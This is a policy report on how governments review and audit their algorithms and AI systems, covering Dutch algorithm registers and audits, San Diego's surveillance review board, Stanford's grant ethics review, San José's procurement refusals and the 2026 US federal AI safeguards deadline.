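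Those ten entries also show that the date of an entry's last change is a poor guide to whether anyone has reviewed the system. All ten concerned checks on people who receive benefits, and nine described systems of the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that compares municipalities' lists of recipients with other government data. All ten were last changed within the same 24 hours in August 2025. Somebody probably updated the texts in one batch, which is useful but doesn't require reviewing the systems.

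Officials describe how registration could plausibly change decisions. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the ministry, says it starts a discussion about whether the impact assessment was on time and whether some applications should end. Lisette Kalshoven of Amsterdam says openness pushes an organisation to keep checking its own processes. But in Digital Government's account, neither names a system that changed as a result. Public pressure was also modest, at least early on. In 2023 the national register had about 400 visitors a week, not counting separate registers such as Amsterdam's.

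### Ten cities and a request for documents

For the Bits of Freedom study, Bagchi tested whether large cities could produce the reviews behind their algorithms by sending freedom of information requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities in 2025. The requests asked for every impact assessment and bias analysis of algorithms in use since January 2022. To keep them manageable, Bagchi limited them to fraud detection and risk profiling in social services and law enforcement, which affect residents most directly. Dutch law requires public bodies to release existing documents but not to create new ones, so Bagchi couldn't simply ask each city for a list of its algorithms.

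The legal deadline was four weeks, with a possible extension of two.

| City | Register entries, September 2025 | Of which in use | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 46 | Three to four months late, with documents |
| Utrecht | 41 | 34 | Three to four months late, with documents |
| The Hague | 37 | 26 | Over six months, no documents before the study ended |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 17 | No reply, then documents after seven months |
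| Groningen | 15 | 14 | Over six weeks, with documents |
| Tilburg | 13 | 9 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | 0 | Over six months, no documents before the study ended |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 0 | On time, with documents |

The number of register entries is a poor guide to whether a city has reviewed its systems. Tilburg had thirteen entries and no assessments, while Nijmegen had no entries but was the only city to release its documents on time. However, Amsterdam and Utrecht, which had the most entries, also released by far the most documents.

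Tilburg's thirteen entries also lend some support to Cath and Jansen's suspicion. They describe the city's less intrusive systems and omit the ones most likely to harm someone. None describes a profiling or fraud-detection algorithm, although according to Bagchi the city uses some that the request covered.

Late replies had several causes. The municipality of Utrecht explained in its formal decision that the search had taken longer than expected. Eindhoven first wanted to suspend the request as too large and said only one employee knew about the algorithms. A month later it said it had no algorithms of that type, which made Bagchi wonder how it had judged the request too large. Other cities knew which documents they needed but couldn't get the responsible people together to decide what to black out. Rotterdam didn't even answer a formal notice that it was breaking the law, and then published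 some documents without telling Bagchi.

These delays measure how well a city handles information requests, not quite how well it reviews algorithms. A city might assess its algorithms very well and still be slow to release the assessments. But Bagchi found that a striking number of the ten had trouble working out which high-impact algorithms they used, which affects the reviews too.

The study could analyse documents from only four cities, Amsterdam, Groningen, Nijmegen and Utrecht, covering eleven algorithms. Cities used seven to look for rule-breaking, such as welfare fraud or crime, and four to help find people with debts or match jobseekers to vacancies. European privacy law requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk, but many algorithms had none. Where an assessment existed, the data protection officer's advice was often hard to find, although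 the law requires the city to ask for it. Cities rarely compared costs with benefits and hardly ever tested whether an algorithm had achieved its purpose.

Groningen was an exception on that last point. It evaluates its algorithms every year and considers whether to keep using them. One of them looks for welfare recipients whose assets exceed the legal limit, and accounted for 24% of the cases in which the city then changed, paused or stopped a benefit. The evaluation also showed that much of the data the algorithm used as filters had no statistical connection with what it was looking for. The city kept those filters because they were relevant to the subject. That may have been sensible, but it meant that the completed review had no effect on this point.

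Elsewhere, officials noticed a serious problem and carried on. Amsterdam's DIAFragma project uses residents' data to find people who may qualify for income support. The minutes of an ethics discussion record that the team was still looking for a legal basis and saw itself as ahead of the legislator. Bagchi calls this knowingly breaking the law. Breda combined data to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, which led to intrusive home visits. Its data protection officer had advised against the project, and the city told the news site Follow the Money that it had continued knowing it had no legal basis.

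Cities did stop some systems. Besides Slimme Check, Amsterdam dropped ProKid+, which predicted which young people were likely to commit a crime, because the risk of discrimination was too high. Utrecht took part in a project that combined data about residents of the Overvecht district to find benefit, tax and housing fraud. The project ended after its dragnet method came to light and turned out to violate privacy rights. Bagchi doesn't trace any of these decisions to a register entry. The register lagged behind the decision to drop ProKid+. The wider programme still has an entry, but the entry doesn't make clear what kind of algorithm the programme uses.

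### Whether registration should be compulsory

Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* calls for a legal duty to register high-impact algorithms. Its main argument is that a voluntary register misleads people. Nearly all cities use algorithms for parking checks and face recognition for passports, but only some list them. A resident of Breda who looked at the register would conclude that the city had no algorithms. Promises have not solved this either, as Nijmegen told its council in May 2024 that it would join the register but still had no entries sixteen months later.

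Bagchi also wants cities to publish their impact assessments without waiting for a request. They could then black out sensitive passages once, when they write the assessments. Cities object that openness would help people evade enforcement. Utrecht, for instance, kept details of its checks on property owners secret so that the owners couldn't switch to other methods. Bagchi accepts that this objection is sometimes justified but thinks cities also use it as an excuse.

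In September 2025 the responsible state secretary, van Marum, told parliament that it was too early for a legal duty to register algorithms. The letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties cites the growing number of entries and the ministries' promise to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The state secretary preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into a standard that auditors can check against. Each organisation's leaders would then account for the audit result to their elected council. The government's audit service would also check the quality and completeness of the existing entries.

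This largely supports attaching the work to existing routines. Since the report for 2023, central government's annual report on its own operations has covered progress with the register, so parliament gets an update every May. But the report doesn't cover municipalities, which accounted for 61% of the register's entries in September 2025.

A legal duty to register algorithms would make a missing entry a breach, for which someone could be held to account. But it wouldn't settle which algorithms count as high-impact, because each city decides that itself. Bagchi therefore recommends that cities use the criteria in the EU's AI Act, involve the data protection officer and write down their reasons. In December 2025, Utrecht's auditors similarly asked for a clearer distinction between high-impact and minor algorithms, according to Gemeente Utrecht.

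The study itself gives a stronger reason for doubt, because cities had not done many of the privacy assessments that are already compulsory for high-risk processing. A duty to register would add work for the same staff, which in Eindhoven seemed to be one person. It would probably produce more entries, but cities might leave the assessment fields blank, as they did in some existing entries.

### What counts as an algorithm

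A compulsory list needs a definition of what belongs on it, and New York City's experience shows why that is difficult. The city created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in 2019 and published its first summary of "high priority" tools in 2020. The summary covered tools built with AI or machine learning and tools that collect or analyse information identifying a person. Martha Norrick, the city's chief analytics officer, said in a webinar reported by Wray that sorting a spreadsheet is technically an algorithm, and that the city didn't want staff to disclose every sorted column.

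Under Mayor Adams, the city ended the separate post and moved its duties into the Office of Data Analytics. The chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, explained that it had been an office of one or two people, who couldn't handle all the work. Standalone arrangements commonly have this weakness, and a review that depends on two people may not continue after a change of mayor, whereas a budget office would keep operating if two employees left. The merger could still have improved the work if the larger office gave it more staff.

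Outsiders can sometimes make their own inventory. In Washington, D.C., the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, found at least 29 automated decision systems across more than 20 agencies, including some that screen housing applicants and others that predict which students will miss school. The group couldn't find them all because many agencies withheld information that companies regarded as trade secrets. Even an incomplete count could be compared with an official list, which Helsinki's residents, for example, can't do.

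### San Diego's separate board

San Diego's surveillance law followed a scandal over streetlights that the city had installed to save energy and help analyse traffic. The streetlights had cameras, and police used the footage in investigations without telling the public, according to the local public broadcaster, KPBS (2024). In 2022 the city council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance. It covers surveillance technology in general, including many tools that don't use AI, but it is a good test of a standalone review with a gate.

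Each San Diego department must list its surveillance tools, write an impact report and a use policy for each one, and hold community meetings. The Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and residents, reviews the documents before the council votes. Every approved technology then needs another review each year, according to *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (Wray, 2022). Tools already in use had a one-year grace period, until September 2023.

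San Diego's inventory went fairly well, identifying more than 300 technologies. Unlike the Dutch register, it established how many reviews were due, so the completion rate could be calculated. Wray (2023), in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*, reports that no tool had gone through the full process by July 2023, two months before the deadline. The council voted unanimously to extend the grace period to 2026.

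StateScoop reports from that meeting that the city would have to review seven or eight technologies a month to finish by September 2026. One speaker assumed that every technology would get a community meeting in each of the nine council districts, which would mean about 2,700 meetings, or 17 a week over the three extra years.

Much of the burden came from the law's definition. According to KPBS, it covered drones and tools for breaking into encrypted phones, but also internet search engines and software for email newsletters. A volunteer board that reviews all of these in the same way will spend much of its time on things that don't matter. Mayor Todd Gloria argued that the law was too broad and would tie up departments with reviews of ordinary technology, and he proposed exempting many such items.

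The proposal and the law that followed exempted more than newsletters. Courthouse News reports that the amendments removed from the board's review security cameras that monitor public facilities, a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also access, and city staff who work on federal task forces. The City of San Diego presented its 2024 ordinance partly as a clarification of the grace period. All of these exemptions reduce the review workload, but exempting a search engine has almost no effect on privacy, while exempting cameras and a police database means residents lose a review of the kind of technology that led to the original law.

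The effect of the reviews is harder to establish. On paper, the review requirement is strong for new tools. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) says that the board and the council must review and approve surveillance technology before the police can use it. For existing tools, the extension let the city continue using them without a review. No review had finished by July 2023, so none could have changed a decision about a tool by then. The first clear result of the backlog was a change to the deadline, followed by a change to the scope of the law.

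Guidance for departments was still being developed years later. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) issued version 1.0 of its compliance guide in March 2026, six months before the extended grace period was due to end. The guide explains how to write the impact report, use policy and annual report that the law requires.

Annual reviews could eventually take the board more time than the backlog of existing tools. Clearing 300 tools over about three years takes roughly eight reviews a month. If the council approved all of them, their annual reviews would come to 25 a month, three times as many, and new purchases would add more. An annual review of an unchanged tool should be much quicker than the first review, but unless it takes less than a third of the time, the board would be busier after clearing the backlog than before.

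## Does review have more effect when money depends on it?

A review seems to have more effect when money is withheld until it is finished, though the evidence comes from separate cases rather than direct comparisons. Stanford held back research grants until an ethics review was complete, and more than half of the researchers surveyed said the review had influenced their projects. US ratings of federal programmes, which only accompanied budget requests, influenced the president's proposals but had little effect on Congress. San José's reviewers have turned down several products. A 2026 deadline led US agencies to withdraw a handful of AI uses, but other uses avoided it by being reclassified. Much AI also reaches organisations without a normal purchase, so a review tied to spending misses it.

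### Accompanying a request or holding back the money

A department can send a risk review along with its request for money. The people who decide may read the review, but they can approve the money whatever it found. With a gate, they hold the money back until the review is finished. Only the gate withholds money from a department that skips the review, though people may describe both arrangements as linking review to the budget.

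Research funders often use the weaker arrangement. The US National Science Foundation judges applications partly on their "broader impacts", and some British and European funders ask for similar statements. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms, because the funders ask about benefits to the public. In one experiment, nanoscience researchers had to submit a register of risks with their applications to a British funder. Most wrote about fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. This is unsurprising, since applicants competing for money have good reason not to advertise their projects' dangers.

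An organization that makes funding depend on review needs to decide whether projects must only complete the review or also satisfy the reviewers. If completion is enough, every funded project will have been reviewed, but the reviewers can't insist on changes. If the reviewers must also be satisfied, they can negotiate changes with applicants, provided they are willing to say no.

### Stanford's review of research grants

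Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is close to the stricter kind of gate. It considers harm to society, which the university's existing ethics board leaves out because its job is to protect people who take part in studies. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, when the review covered 41 proposals to an AI research institute at Stanford. Six were for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. The process had five steps:

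1. Applicants wrote a statement of at least a page about the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also had to explain how the design of the project would reduce those risks.
2. The institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund on merit and passed them to the review panel.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying proposals.
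4. The panel either recommended a project or asked the researchers to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
5. The institute released the money. It had kept the final decision for itself, so the panel could only recommend against a grant.

The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, so the review's effect must have been to change the projects.

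Some teams committed to specific changes. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. Other commitments were weaker. A team working on sensors that detect stress in employees first told the panel how it would protect the data, but did not address what employers might do with a commercial version. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper from the project.

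Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, compared with 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. The small gap suggests that much of the influence came from writing the statement and reading the comments, before the panel delayed any proposals. One engineer described setting aside two hours with colleagues to think of bad uses for their technology, so that the panel wouldn't embarrass them by pointing out something obvious.

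Making funding depend on the review still mattered because it brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who had passed without a second round would do so only if required.

Interviews with 16 grantees suggested a smaller effect. Only four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant, including a new research question centred on privacy. Six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely started. Five reported no change. The last had already collected the data that worried the panel, so a review required for funding evidently doesn't come early in every project, though it does in most.

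All of this evidence comes from what researchers said about themselves. Outside interviewers asked the questions, which may have made it easier to be frank, but nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some had applied because they liked the idea of the review. Researchers from 12 of the 35 seed projects didn't answer the survey. If the review had no effect on those 12, the share of projects it influenced would be about 38% rather than 58%. The organisers planned to use the annual grant reports to check whether teams had kept their promises, but it was too early to do so.

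The review has since covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from its organisers and Stanford HAI, which funds the research (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The letter gives no new figure for how many projects changed, but it describes one case in which a team that wanted to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that its tool could also help someone design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions, and the team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists. The team found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the reviewers for more help, which led them to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

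The letter advised the National Science Foundation on how it could do something similar. Drawing on first-hand experience, it recommended adding one or two specialists to the foundation's existing panels, and suggested this might take less time than setting up a separate process.

### A score for every federal programme

The best-studied attempt to tie review to a national budget was the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which rated US federal programmes of every kind, from veterans' benefits to the printing of banknotes. Although PART was not about AI, it is useful here because it made review part of the budget round on a large scale and produced scores that researchers could compare with each programme's funding.

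President George W. Bush's administration introduced the tool in full in 2003. Examiners at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, answered a list of yes-or-no questions in consultation with each programme's officials. The answers produced four marks out of 100, which OMB combined as follows:

score = 0.2 × purpose + 0.1 × planning + 0.2 × management + 0.5 × results

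A programme with 80 for purpose, 60 for planning, 70 for management and 40 for results would have a weighted score of 16 + 6 + 14 + 20 = 56. OMB wanted to base budget decisions on results, so results made up half of the score.

*Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2005) compared the scores with the president's proposed budget for 2005. Programmes that scored ten points higher typically had a proposed budget change four to five percentage points more generous. Programmes whose scores rose from one year to the next also did better in the budget, although their political character had presumably stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the link arose only because examiners gave higher scores to programmes the administration already liked.

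The link between scores and budgets was weak, however. Veterans Compensation and a programme that helped states with the cost of jailing illegal immigrants both scored 15, but the president proposed a 16% increase for Veterans Compensation and no money for the other programme. Most of Gilmour and Lewis's statistical models explained less than a third of the variation in budgets, even though they included political and other factors as well as the score. The scores also mattered less for programmes with budgets above $500 million, which tend to have powerful supporters.

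The results mark had less influence than its weight implied. Among programmes rated for the first time that year, it was almost unrelated to the proposed budget, while the mark for purpose was strongly related. One likely reason is that OMB judged 41% of those programmes to lack adequate measures of their results. Stating a clear purpose is much easier than measuring results, so good paperwork could raise a programme's score, much as Power feared it would in audits.

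Congress, which makes the final decision on federal spending, showed little interest in the scores. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2005), a report by Congress's own audit office, found that committee staff doubted the tool, the way it defined programmes and the usefulness of its measures. Most said they would be more likely to use the ratings if OMB consulted them early about what to assess and how. As of February 2005, agencies had not fully carried out most of the more than 1,700 recommendations that came from the ratings.

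Relations with Congress then got worse. Nextgov's *Congress hears debate on PART's value* (2006) describes a House Appropriations Committee report that called the ratings redundant and of no use in justifying budgets. The committee also approved a restriction on funding for PART, according to Fraser and Muccio's *House Appropriators' PART Prohibition Perpetuates Wasteful Spending* (2006). Fraser and Muccio supported PART and saw the restriction as retaliation for ratings that had exposed failing programmes in an area overseen by one of the committee's subcommittees.

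PART therefore had its clearest effect on the office that ran it. An AI review in a city budget could have the same limitation. If the mayor's staff rate the systems, the ratings may well shape the mayor's draft budget, but the council has no reason to follow them unless it trusts how the staff produced them.

### What cities refuse to buy

A purchase is simpler to block than a budget, since one office can refuse to let it go ahead. In San José, a department that wants to buy an AI system must first go to the city's digital privacy officer. According to the city's *AI Handbook* (2024), the officer estimates the risk mainly from how badly the system could hurt someone and whether that person can opt out. For riskier systems, the department completes an impact assessment and the supplier fills in a fact sheet about how the system works. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then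 review the project, and can approve it, deny it or recommend changes.

The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice*, a public list of past decisions by the privacy officer, shows that refusals do happen.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Light poles with cameras and sensors | Refused | Insecure handling of video |
| Bands that track children at school | Refused | Sensitive data and unclear benefit |
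| Cameras that identify and follow homeless people | Refused | Highly invasive without an immediate threat |
| Sharing licence-plate data through a supplier's database | Refused | Other police agencies could use it for banned purposes, such as immigration checks |
| AI cameras that measure traffic safety | Approved | No audio, and only short video clips kept |

This is better evidence that review has an effect than most city registers offer, because each refusal is a decision with a stated reason. But the city chose the examples and doesn't date most of them. They come from a privacy review that also covers technology without AI, and there is no total, so readers can't calculate how often it refuses. Seattle IT, that city's technology department, gave its council something closer to a total, reporting 22 approved AI products and 16 pilots. Eight of the pilots had ended in a decision and one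 was on hold.

San José's approach has spread through the GovAI Coalition, which the city leads. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the coalition published the supplier fact sheet and standard contract clauses for any public agency to use.

Unlike a gate, contract clauses such as Amsterdam's terms on disclosure and audits give the buyer rights after it has signed. They can affect a purchase beforehand if a supplier refuses to accept them. After signing, they change something only if the city asks for the information and acts on it, so the clauses alone are not evidence that Amsterdam has altered or refused a purchase.

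Without such clauses, a city or state may have no right to investigate. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. About 5% dealt with transparency and 2% with fairness and accountability, while 77% were standard legal text. Their main example of the risk is Michigan, where a system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The contract had no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent audits. They think such clauses could have exposed the errors in time, which is plausible, though someone would still have had to order the audit.

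Buyers are also often in a weak position. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 18 employees who handle AI purchases in seven US cities. Some said suppliers cited trade secrets to avoid basic questions about performance or training data. Others felt unable to interpret the figures suppliers did provide, or had colleagues who saw the review as an obstacle to getting a product they wanted. Many states also share contracts that one state has negotiated for all of them. This saves work and can increase their bargaining power, but if the first state leaves out the safeguards, the others don't get them either.

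### The federal deadline of April 2026

The US government has set conditions on federal agencies' use of AI, whether or not they are buying anything. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by OMB, which had also run PART, gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks them.

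There are two main exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

Soon after the deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported very uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

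| Department or agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and retired or rolled back four |
| State | Retired one use that had been a pilot, and gave no information on appeals for two others |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished |
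| Environmental Protection Agency | Moved one use out of the high-impact category and had another that did not yet meet the rules |
| Energy | Moved two uses out of the high-impact category and waived one requirement for a third |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

The inventories show at least five uses that agencies retired or rolled back, and three that they moved out of the high-impact category. Some of the reclassification may be correct, because two of the three were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, and a general office tool may not be the main basis for any important decision. But reclassifying a use also removes the duty to have safeguards, and it takes much less work than testing a system.

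Waivers were rare. The Energy Department's waiver covered the independent review of a document search tool, which the department didn't classify as high-impact. Agencies may not have needed waivers if they could miss the deadline and keep using their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency kept using its system while it was still working on the requirements. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, a high-impact app that identifies people from photographs taken during law enforcement operations, but had not posted an updated inventory. The department had been in a partial shutdown for over 50 days, but agencies had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024, when the Biden administration issued an earlier version.

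This gate is weaker than Stanford's because the agency controls most of it. Its own officials decide whether a system is high-impact, whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to grant a waiver. If they enforce the rule, they also lose a tool they rely on. Stanford researchers, by contrast, didn't have the money yet and needed someone else to release it.

### AI that nobody buys

A lot of AI doesn't pass through purchasing gates. Johnson and colleagues found that the seven cities they studied often acquired AI outside the conventional purchasing process. Many products were free or cost too little to require competitive bids, and the cities often didn't know which AI their employees and suppliers were using. Seven cities are too few to show how common this is, but cheap and free tools are available everywhere.

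Software that a city already has can also gain AI features. Under San José's handbook, a new version or a change in what a product does can trigger a review. The handbook also warns that consultants may use AI in their work for the city. Both provisions depend on someone noticing and telling the privacy officer.

Review at contract renewal can catch some of what was missed at the original purchase. Kim and Kesari point out that governments now acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts to which suppliers have added AI features. They want suppliers to submit an updated fact sheet at each renewal, and governments to refuse to renew contracts for untested high-risk systems. The supplier wants the next payment, so at renewal the government regains some of the leverage it had before first signing.

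But renewals are infrequent. The more than 600 state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari examined lasted seven years on average. If new AI features arrive evenly over a seven-year contract and the city reviews them only at renewal, the average wait is three and a half years. Two-year contracts would cut that to one year but would require more frequent negotiations. Kim and Kesari also recommend shorter contracts, and want suppliers to update the fact sheet whenever they retrain a model or its use changes.

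Suppose a city takes on 20 AI tools in a year. It buys eight, six arrive in updates to existing software, and staff sign up for six free ones. A required review before purchase covers 40% of the tools. Reviews at contract renewal eventually raise that to 70% by adding the tools that arrived in updates, but they miss the free tools, which have no contract to renew.

To cover tools that cost the city nothing, the rule has to apply to use as well as spending. San José's privacy review covers any new technology that a department wants to adopt, so the city could turn down tracking bands for schoolchildren even though the supplier had offered to pay it $10,000. But when an employee opens a free account, there may be no proposal to review and no invoice to hold back. The city then has to rely on staff to report what they use, or on its IT department to block what it hasn't approved.

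## What do regular audits of AI find, and are the findings acted on?

Public auditors who examine AI usually find gaps, and the organisations they audit usually accept most of the recommendations but are slow to carry them out. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of nine government algorithms did not meet basic requirements. When state auditors followed up in 2026 on their 2023 audit of New York City, the city had only partly carried out their three recommendations. The city also requires a separate yearly audit of AI hiring tools, but this requirement has not worked better. Researchers could find few of these audits, and when the responsible city agency checked 32 companies, it found one problem where state auditors found at least 17.

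### The audit cycle

An auditor compares what an organisation does with a set of criteria, such as a law or the organisation's own policy. The work usually has five steps:

1. The auditors plan what to examine, often by looking for the highest risks.
2. They test it against the criteria by reading documents, interviewing staff and trying things out.
3. They report what they found and recommend improvements.
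4. The managers respond to each recommendation.
5. The auditors come back later to check whether the managers did what they promised.

Without the fifth step, managers can accept every recommendation in the fourth and then do nothing. If they know that the auditors will return and publish the result, they can expect the next report to include any promises they haven't kept.

Some of the clearest examples of audit follow-up working have nothing to do with AI. The New York City Comptroller, the city's own auditor, found that a commission responsible for auditing city agencies' employment practices had skipped 27 agencies between 2013 and 2016. The commission disagreed with two of the three recommendations and did not respond to the third, yet by the follow-up it had carried out all three and audited the 27 agencies. The threat of losing funds can add to the pressure. When a follow-up showed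 that a local business improvement district had not carried out some recommendations, the Comptroller called on the city to withhold the district's funds. The district then signed a contract with the city for the first time since 2019. The Comptroller's office had reason to publicise these successes, so they don't show how often follow-up works.

The effect of an audit depends on three shares multiplied together:

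share of problems fixed = share found × share accepted × share carried out

Suppose auditors find 60% of the problems, and managers accept 90% of the recommendations and carry out half of those. Then 27% of the problems get fixed, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think the audit had been very successful.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits central government, used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms to audit, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The government had no set of basic requirements to test them against, so the court first developed criteria in 2021, in consultation with many government organisations. The court's full report has chapters on governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics.

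The results come from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

| What the algorithm helps to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Match traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Check welfare payments | Met all requirements |
| Award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
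| Assess businesses' claims for COVID-19 support | Weak IT controls |
| Assess applications for state pensions | Weak IT controls |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | No check for bias |
| Check the quality of passport photographs | The agency could not verify the results and had not assessed data protection |
| Check whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |

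The auditors sought out risky algorithms, so the failure rate of two in three doesn't apply to the government as a whole. The failures also differ in how familiar they are to auditors. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data, a problem that any IT auditor would look for. Bias is less familiar, and it could do the most harm in the crime forecasts and passport photographs.

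An algorithm could also pass an audit without anyone knowing how useful it was. The algorithm that checks welfare payments compares government records and sends municipalities a signal when something looks wrong. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), government answers to parliament, acknowledges that there were no figures on how often municipalities followed up these signals or whether they were correct. The social affairs ministry had asked for better information, partly because of the Court's work.

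The state secretary for digitalisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court found the reactions of the police and the migration service worrying because they seemed to contradict that promise. In October 2022 the justice minister denied that the police had been dismissive. The minister said that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and that most of the others were measures the police had taken, such as periodic testing, but had not documented well enough. That may be true, but an auditor can't tell whether an unrecorded test took place.

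The justice ministry also asked why the Court regarded a simple search algorithm for migration as high-risk, and how it could be biased. But it promised an impact analysis and accepted that it was still responsible for software it had outsourced. Five months after the audit, the police were listing possible measures and the migration directorate was planning an analysis, but neither had reported a change to its algorithm.

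### What central government knows about its AI

Two years later the Court took a broader and shallower approach, asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All of them replied. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) reports 433 systems. According to the full report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 120 were in use at the time, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended.

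The organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because they had set no goals beforehand. About 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the national algorithm register. Experiments and discontinued systems may not belong there, but even if all 22 were in use, they would make up only 18% of the systems in use.

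The organisations reported these figures themselves, which the Court saw as a problem in itself. They rated most of their systems as "minimal risk", and a low rating spares them extra requirements. Many of these ratings were provisional. In a presentation of the findings, van Noordt (2024) quotes an organisation that had labelled its simpler systems as minimal risk and expected to reclassify some "when we get round to the actual classification". The US agencies that moved AI uses out of the high-impact category around their deadline had the same incentive to choose a lower rating.

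The number of discontinued systems is also a poor measure of how well reviews work. Organisations said that 82 of the 141 systems they had ended had performed as expected or better. Some ended because nobody had time to develop them further.

### Three algorithms a year

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) now also examines algorithms in its annual accountability audit, which checks each ministry's finances and management and is published every May. Szabó (2025), then the responsible state secretary, told parliament that the Court would examine three algorithms that year, as in previous years. The Court's report on 2024 covers a tool that the benefits agency UWV uses to look for people who are unemployed through their own fault. For the 2025 audit, the Court planned to look at algorithms used by customs and the police.

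This is an attached review, and its timetable seems dependable because the accountability audit happens every year anyway. But it covers few systems. At three a year, the Court would need 40 years to examine the 120 AI systems in use in 2024, even if no new ones appeared. Most organisations can therefore expect that the Court will never audit their system, so the audits have to influence them mainly by example.

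The police have had two such audits, so it is possible to see whether they learned from the first. The 2025 audit covered iTrechter, a police system that applies profiles to data. The Court told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) that the police had used objective information to justify the characteristics they used, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral characteristic disadvantages a particular group. They had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment, and for about half of the profiles examined they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data.

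Four years earlier the Court had criticised the police for not checking their crime forecasts for bias. The police may well have improved that system since, but a similar gap in the second, different system suggests that they did not apply the lesson across the organisation.

It is also unclear whether the Court will check iTrechter again. An annex to its report on the justice ministry gives criteria for following up formal shortcomings, and the Court told parliament that its 2026 audit would assess the ministry's measures on two of these shortcomings. One is a backlog in security approvals. Only 12% of the ministry's high-risk IT systems had approval in July 2025. The report covers iTrechter separately, in a chapter on bodies outside central government, and the Court's answers about the system do not mention a later check.

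### Rotterdam's welfare model

City auditors work closer to the systems they examine but have no power over other cities. Rotterdam's audit office examined the model that gave welfare recipients a risk score for fraud. According to Compact, a Dutch professional journal, the office warned that the model might be using gender and residential area. The audit probably contributed to the city's decision to stop work on an improved version, but the wider debate about welfare algorithms may also have influenced it.

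The office's finding that Rotterdam lacked a full list of its algorithms seems to have had less effect, since the city's register entries were still far from complete in September 2025.

A member of parliament asked the national government about local authorities' use of algorithms. According to Compact, the interior minister decided against a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for investigating their own systems. A city without an active audit office could therefore have the same kind of model and never learn about the problem.

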